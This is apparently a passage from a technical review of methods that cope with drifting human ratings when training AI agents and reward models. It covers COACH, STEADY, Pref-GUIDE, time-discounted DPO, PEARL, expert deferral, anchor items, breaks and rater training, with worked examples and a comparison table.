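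The kidney experiment shows how hard it is to decide which changes in people's choices should count. Some people came to rely more on a few facts. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people's earlier choices are the better guide if fatigue caused the change, and the later ones if they were working out what they believed. Other people's choices never settled, perhaps because they hadn't formed a view or because they thought afresh about each case. Keswani and colleagues therefore suggest asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

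When raters are paid to judge an agent for someone else, how closely their experience matches the user's matters more than whether they preferred something earlier or later. Suppose a rater gives a cheerful greeting an 8 the first time and a 4 the fiftieth. For a museum guide that most visitors use once, the 8 is the better estimate of what visitors will think. For an assistant that greets the same person every morning, the 4 may be closer, although fifty greetings in an afternoon could be more tiresome than fifty spread over two months.

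## Tests of methods that allow for drift

A developer who expects ratings to drift can change how the agent learns from them or how people give them. Researchers have tested new learning methods far more than new ways of collecting ratings, and many of the tests used simulated drift.

### Feedback relative to current performance

MacGlashan and colleagues designed the COACH algorithm for scores that reflect an action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour. In reinforcement learning notation, the advantage is

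A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here, s is the agent's situation and a is an action. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total if it behaves as usual from the start. Once the agent always takes a in s, Q(s, a) equals V(s), so praise for that action should fade to nothing.

COACH doesn't store a prediction of each action's score. It uses each score to change the policy directly:

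change in policy = learning rate × score × gradient / probability of the action

The gradient is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, so a positive score raises the action's probability and a negative score lowers it. Dividing by that probability prevents the agent from favouring an action merely because it tries that action often. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that if scores match the advantage, the agent settles on a policy that no small change would improve.

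The proof also covers a trainer who becomes stricter about every action by the same amount. Suppose a robot turns left with probability p and right otherwise. The average change in p is then proportional to

score for left − score for right

If turning left earns +1 and turning right earns −1, the difference is 2. If the trainer becomes three points harsher, the scores are −2 and −4, and the difference is still 2. The robot still learns to turn left, although less smoothly, because each score now discourages the action it follows. But if the trainer gives left −2 and doesn't respond to right, the robot learns to turn right.

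MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a wheeled robot that chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, using images from a camera. The trainer gave scores of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the software credited each score to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or hiding from it, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's scores, the robot learned the three behaviours that the trainer taught directly but failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts.

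TAMER also unlearned a behaviour when the trainer rewarded it less strongly than before, as when the robot stopped remaining near a ball in the demonstration. Suppose many quick rewards had taught TAMER to predict a reward of 4 for staying, and it predicted 3 for moving forward. If a single reward of 1 pulls the prediction for staying halfway towards 1, that prediction drops to 2.5, which is below 3, so the robot moves forward. With COACH, any positive reward makes staying more likely.

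The researchers designed this case to show the fault, and one of them was the trainer. The trainer deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved, which suits COACH. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how well COACH works with ordinary trainers, whose scores may not match the advantage. In the virtual dog experiment, for example, people punished a dog for repeating an adequate route, although the formula predicts a score near zero.

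COACH also needs a trainer for as long as the agent is learning. A developer can't safely save the scores and reuse them later, because a score given to an earlier policy may be wrong for the current one.

### Rescaling each rater's scores

After their experiment with repeated robot clips, Yu and colleagues developed STEADY, a filter that estimates what each rater means by a good or a bad score. It splits a rater's first 20 scores into a good group (those above the average) and a bad group (the rest). It then adds each new score to whichever group leaves the two groups further apart.

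Suppose the good group contains 8 and 9, the bad group contains 4 and 5, and the rater now gives a 6. When the groups don't overlap, the distance between them is the difference between their averages. Putting the 6 in the good group gives a distance of 7.67 − 4.5, or 3.17. Putting it in the bad group gives 8.5 − 5, or 3.5, which is larger, so STEADY labels the 6 as bad. A fixed cut-off at 5 would have labelled it good.

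STEADY also gives each label a weight. A score further from the other group than its own group's average gets a weight above 1, and a score between the two averages gets a weight below 1. If a score could plausibly belong to either group, the filter moves outliers between the groups to reduce the overlap.

Yu and colleagues used each person's feedback to train a separate TAMER agent on the button-pressing task, then ran each agent ten times on the real robot. They measured success with a programmed reward that could range from −50 to 14.

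| Feedback used for training | Average reward compared with STEADY |
|---|---|
| Good-or-bad labels | 4.22 lower |
| Scores, with those above 5 labelled good | 4.99 lower |
| Raw scores minus 5 | 5.12 lower |
| Scores, with those above the average of the last 20 labelled good | 6.07 lower |

All these differences were statistically significant. The good-or-bad labels came from a separate group of people, but the other three methods used the same scores as STEADY.

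The moving average did worst, even though it follows the rater's standard and so should cope best with drift. This is probably because it also follows the robot's performance. The 100 clips came from six attempts, so a window of 20 scores covers little more than one attempt. In a good attempt, many good movements would fall below the recent average and get a bad label. The researchers chose 20 after trying sizes from 1 to 200, so a longer window probably would not help.

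STEADY keeps a rater's old scores, so it adjusts slowly if the rater becomes stricter. In the example above, if a movement that used to earn 8 now earns 6, the filter labels it bad. STEADY's advantage may therefore come mainly from allowing for differences in how people use the scale, not from correcting drift. However, it needs no extra ratings, which saves raters' time.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* lets the rating scale change during training. Its method takes one attempt from each rating class, ranks these attempts by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between each attempt's rank and its class. The method matched or outperformed rival methods in six simulated robot tasks, but a program generated the ratings in those tests from the true reward. The eight people in the human study rated a fixed set of clips, so the study didn't test whether changing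 the classes helps with real drift.

Those eight people could choose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. The method still learned faster from their ratings than an earlier rating-based method did. But its mathematical guarantees assume that every attempt in a higher class is better than every attempt in a lower one. A rater who calls a mediocre attempt "good" in the first week and a better one "neutral" in the fifth breaks this assumption.

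### Comparing scores given seconds apart

*Pref-GUIDE* assumes that a rater's standard hardly changes within five seconds. It compares the scores of all 45 possible pairs among ten consecutive clips, which together last about five seconds. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, this margin is 0.1, so scores of 0.60 and 0.65 count as equal, while 0.80 beats 0.60. It then moves forward by one clip and repeats the comparisons, so ten minutes of scores produce more than 50,000 labelled pairs, many of them repeats. A reward model learns from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula.

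If a rater becomes 0.4 points harsher over eight minutes, the change within five seconds is only 0.004 points, far too small to affect most comparisons. But an agent that improves by 0.4 points over eight minutes produces the same difference. The method therefore removes slow changes whether they come from the rater or the agent. The reward model can compare early and late behaviour only by generalising from comparisons between moments close together.

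A second version trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 raters, then has all the models vote on every pair of clips. If clip A gets 30 votes, clip B gets 10 and the other 10 are ties, the label for A is (30 + 5)/50, or 0.7. A final reward model learns from these labels.

The test used the scores from the three video games described earlier. After the 50 people stopped scoring, the agents trained on the learned rewards for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The main comparison was with GUIDE, an earlier method that fits a reward model to the raw scores by regression.

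The single-rater version clearly outperformed GUIDE in all three games with scores from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests. It did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt when scores from all 50 people were used. Comparing nearby scores doesn't help much if the rater isn't paying attention, because the comparisons are then unreliable too.

Voting gave the best results in all three games, both with the top 15 people and with all 50, except that a single reward model trained on everyone's combined data did better in bowling. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, voting also outperformed a detailed reward designed by experts. The researchers had no such reward for bowling.

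These results come from real scores, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from removing drift. The agents did worse without the five-second limit, as expected if standards drifted. They also did worse without the margin for ties, which suggests that ordinary noise was part of the problem.

Voting also takes a lot of human time. The 50 people gave about 21 hours of feedback in all. If most raters share a mistaken belief or have tired of the same behaviour, the vote will preserve the error.

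### Giving old comparisons less weight

When ratings span months, a developer may want recent ones to count for more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version minimises

sum of γ^k × (−log P)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice, k is the comparison's age in time steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison loses about half its weight after 14 steps and more than 90% after 50. With the same γ, if a dataset's comparisons are spread evenly over 100 steps, those from the latest 20 steps make up about 65% of the total weight.

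The mathematical analysis recommends

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where B is an upper limit on how much preferences change in total, d is the number of features the policy uses, and T is the number of time steps. For example, if B is 2, d is 8 and T is 100, γ should be 0.95. The developer has to know B in advance. The theoretical limit on the method's error also shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Standard methods need only four times as many when preferences are fixed.

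All the tests used simulated drift. In one, an automatic reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. When the two models disagreed on more than 70% of pairs and the switch came late, the discounted method predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than standard DPO. When the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well.

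In another test, Son and colleagues gradually changed survey opinions from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method reached more than 60% accuracy on the final opinions, compared with around 55% for standard methods. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference.

In a third test, the labels came first from a model that rewarded helpfulness and then from one that rewarded safety. The researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer who doesn't know when preferences changed couldn't do.

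Discounting older labels favors the newest preferences, which makes sense if users' tastes have really changed. But if raters have grown tired, it gives the most weight to the least accurate labels. It also discards useful information about anything that hasn't changed.

*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also weights preferences by time, but across the turns of a single conversation. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) avoids retraining by having a reward model infer a person's current preferences from a few recent examples. Its mathematical analysis finds that choices alone don't provide enough information for this, so the method also uses the time people took to choose. But as the phone surveys showed, response times can drift too, because people become more skilled or less careful. A model that treats quick answers as signs of strong preferences could mistake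 either change for a change in taste.

### Forgetting only what has changed

People rarely change all their preferences at once. A user who begins to prefer long answers to short ones may still want a formal tone. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, therefore designed a system that increases its uncertainty only for the features where its predictions have started to fail.

The system chooses one of several language models' replies to show a user, then learns from the user's score for that reply. It gives each reply a value of

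predicted score + constant × recent error × uncertainty

and shows the reply with the highest value. The uncertainty is low for replies similar to ones that users have often scored. The recent error is a running average for each user:

new recent error = 0.3 × old recent error + 0.7 × latest error

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the system predicts 0.8 for a long reply, and the user gives it 0.3. If the system's recent error for this user was 0.1, the new error of 0.5 is surprisingly large. The system then assigns more uncertainty to replies with similar features, and its recent error for this user rises to 0.38. Both changes make it more likely to try replies whose scores it can't predict well.

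Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on the PRISM dataset of chatbot scores, which covers 1,500 users and 21 language models. The scores came from real people, but the researchers simulated the change in preferences. Under moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than always choosing the reply with the highest predicted score. It also scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount or discard all old data equally. When preferences didn't change, it did about as well as always choosing the highest prediction. A model that never updated did worse than choosing at random.

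Real users would make the task harder, because a large error doesn't always mean a changed preference. PEARL could treat inconsistent scoring, which also occurs in PRISM, as a new preference and start experimenting needlessly. Someone who became stricter about everything would also cause errors across many features, even though the best reply for that person hadn't changed.

### Relying on people while they are accurate

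For questions with correct answers, a system can measure a person's accuracy directly. Mou and colleagues designed a classifier that passes a question to a human expert when the expert is more likely to be right at that time of day or point in the session. It answers the rest itself. If the classifier has a 90% chance of being right, it should pass the question on in the morning, when the expert is 95% accurate, but not in the afternoon, when the expert is 85% accurate.

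The system learns how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and accounts for whether recent answers were correct. The researchers tested it on images, first with simulated experts based on the accuracy of three real annotators, then by replaying those annotators' answers.

| Annotator | Accuracy if the system ignores time | Accuracy if it allows for drift | Gain with real answers |
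|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

Each annotator had given only 200 answers, and the smallest gain with real answers could be due to chance. The system had also learned each annotator's usual pattern in advance. Hiding all information about whether recent answers were correct reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from knowing that pattern, which the system wouldn't know for a new annotator.

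The other tests used simulated experts. For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues based the drift on a study of trainee radiologists' working week but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to compare. When the method allowed for drift, the probability of ranking an X-ray with a given finding above one without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. For hate speech, they invented three patterns of changing accuracy, and the gains were about one percentage point.

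This approach could help with safety labels that someone can check, but not with judgements such as which of two jokes is funnier. A system that rarely consults a person may also fail to notice that they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest consulting people occasionally to check. They also warn that someone could use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers.

### Anchor items

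An anchor is an item of fixed quality that a developer repeatedly inserts among new items. If its score changes, the rater has probably changed. With several anchors of different quality, the developer can tell whether the rater has become stricter or is using less of the scale.

Suppose two sets of anchors average 3 and 8 in the first week, and 4 and 7 in the fifth. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, so

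later score = 2.2 + 0.6 × original score

A new item that gets 6 in the fifth week would have scored (6 − 2.2)/0.6, or about 6.3, in the first week. A developer could apply this correction before training the reward model.

The correction is only as precise as the anchor scores. If the random noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two sessions' averages, each over 25 anchors, has a standard error of 0.28 points, so a half-point shift would be hard to distinguish from noise. In a session of 200 items, 25 anchors take up an eighth of the rater's work, and halving the error would take 100 anchors per session.

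Anchors can also cause the drift they are supposed to measure. A rater who sees the same clip every day may tire of it while judging new clips as before. One remedy is to use many clips that fresh raters scored equally and show each rater a different selection every time. Raters may also recognise a striking clip and repeat their old score. Yu and colleagues used repeats to measure changes in scores but didn't correct for them, so their experiment doesn't show whether anchors lead to better agents.

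### Breaks and written standards

Breaks should help with fatigue and habituation. The midday recovery in trainee radiologists' reports is encouraging but indirect evidence of this. A better test would be to randomly assign raters to different break times and compare their scores for anchor items before and after the breaks.

A ten-minute paid break every hour takes up a sixth of the working time. It may do little to reverse a shift in raters' standard of judgement, which can last overnight, and raters can habituate faster after each break.

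Written standards instead give raters a fixed description to compare each item with. They may partly explain why the people who scored simulated robot navigation were so consistent, but nobody compared those people with raters who had no guidelines. In the hate speech experiment, written definitions didn't prevent drift.

Guidelines for raters take little work to write compared with months of rating, but they can remove real differences of opinion as well as drift. If the guidelines require high scores for brief answers, the ratings will no longer show which users prefer detail.

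### Training raters to judge in a particular way

Developers can also teach people to judge in the way that the learning method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle collects coins and drives to a destination. The researchers tried to influence which of two rules people followed when comparing short stretches of driving.

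One rule, partial return, adds up the rewards within each stretch. The other, regret, measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. For example, a winning lottery ticket has a higher partial return than a losing one, but buying either was a poor decision if tickets cost more than they pay out on average.

Regret is the more promising rule for reducing drift because it compares an action with the best available one rather than with what the agent usually does. In the virtual dog experiment, a person who consistently scored by regret would have given the same step the same score whether the dog had previously done well or badly.

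The researchers taught ten people to calculate partial return and ten to calculate regret, while another ten received neither kind of training. Each person then judged 50 pairs. Both kinds of training made people follow the intended rule more closely (p < 0.01). Comparisons from people taught regret produced successful agents more often than comparisons from untrained people. Comparisons from people taught partial return produced comparatively poor agents.

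In a follow-up, people learned a rule in the first game and then judged pairs from a different one. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret didn't make people follow that rule more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game tired people out, and those who had learned regret reported being less able to focus. But untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well, so the training had less room to help. The agents still learned better rewards from both trained groups.

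Changing the question raters are asked takes less effort than training them. With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect on how closely people followed regret.

These experiments used real people but didn't test for drift, because no participants were retested a week later to see whether the training had lasted. Rating by regret also requires people to know the best possible action, which is realistic in a small game but not when they judge a long answer about tax law.

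### Which kinds of drift each method can correct

Few of these tests separated one kind of drift from another. The table shows the expected effect of each method on three kinds, based on how the method works.

| Method | Rater becomes stricter about everything | Rater tires of one behaviour | Rater becomes careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| COACH | Cancels on average if the trainer scores every action | Agent learns to avoid that behaviour | Learning slows or goes wrong |
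| STEADY | Adjusts slowly | No correction | Middling scores count for less |
| Comparing scores within five seconds | Removes slow changes | No correction | Voting removes some errors |
| Discounting old comparisons | Already cancels within each comparison | Favours the tired rater's view | Gives the least accurate labels more weight |
| PEARL | Causes needless experimentation | Follows the tired user's view | May mistake errors for new preferences |
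| Deferring to accurate experts | Helps only if someone can check the answers | Helps only if someone can check the answers | Sends that person fewer questions |
| Anchor items | Corrects the scores | Misses it unless the anchors show that behaviour | Reveals it but can't recover lost information |
| Breaks | May have little effect | Should reverse much of it | Should reduce it |
| Written standards | May reduce it | No correction | Little effect |
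| Training raters | May reduce it | Little effect | May make it worse if the rule is tiring to apply |
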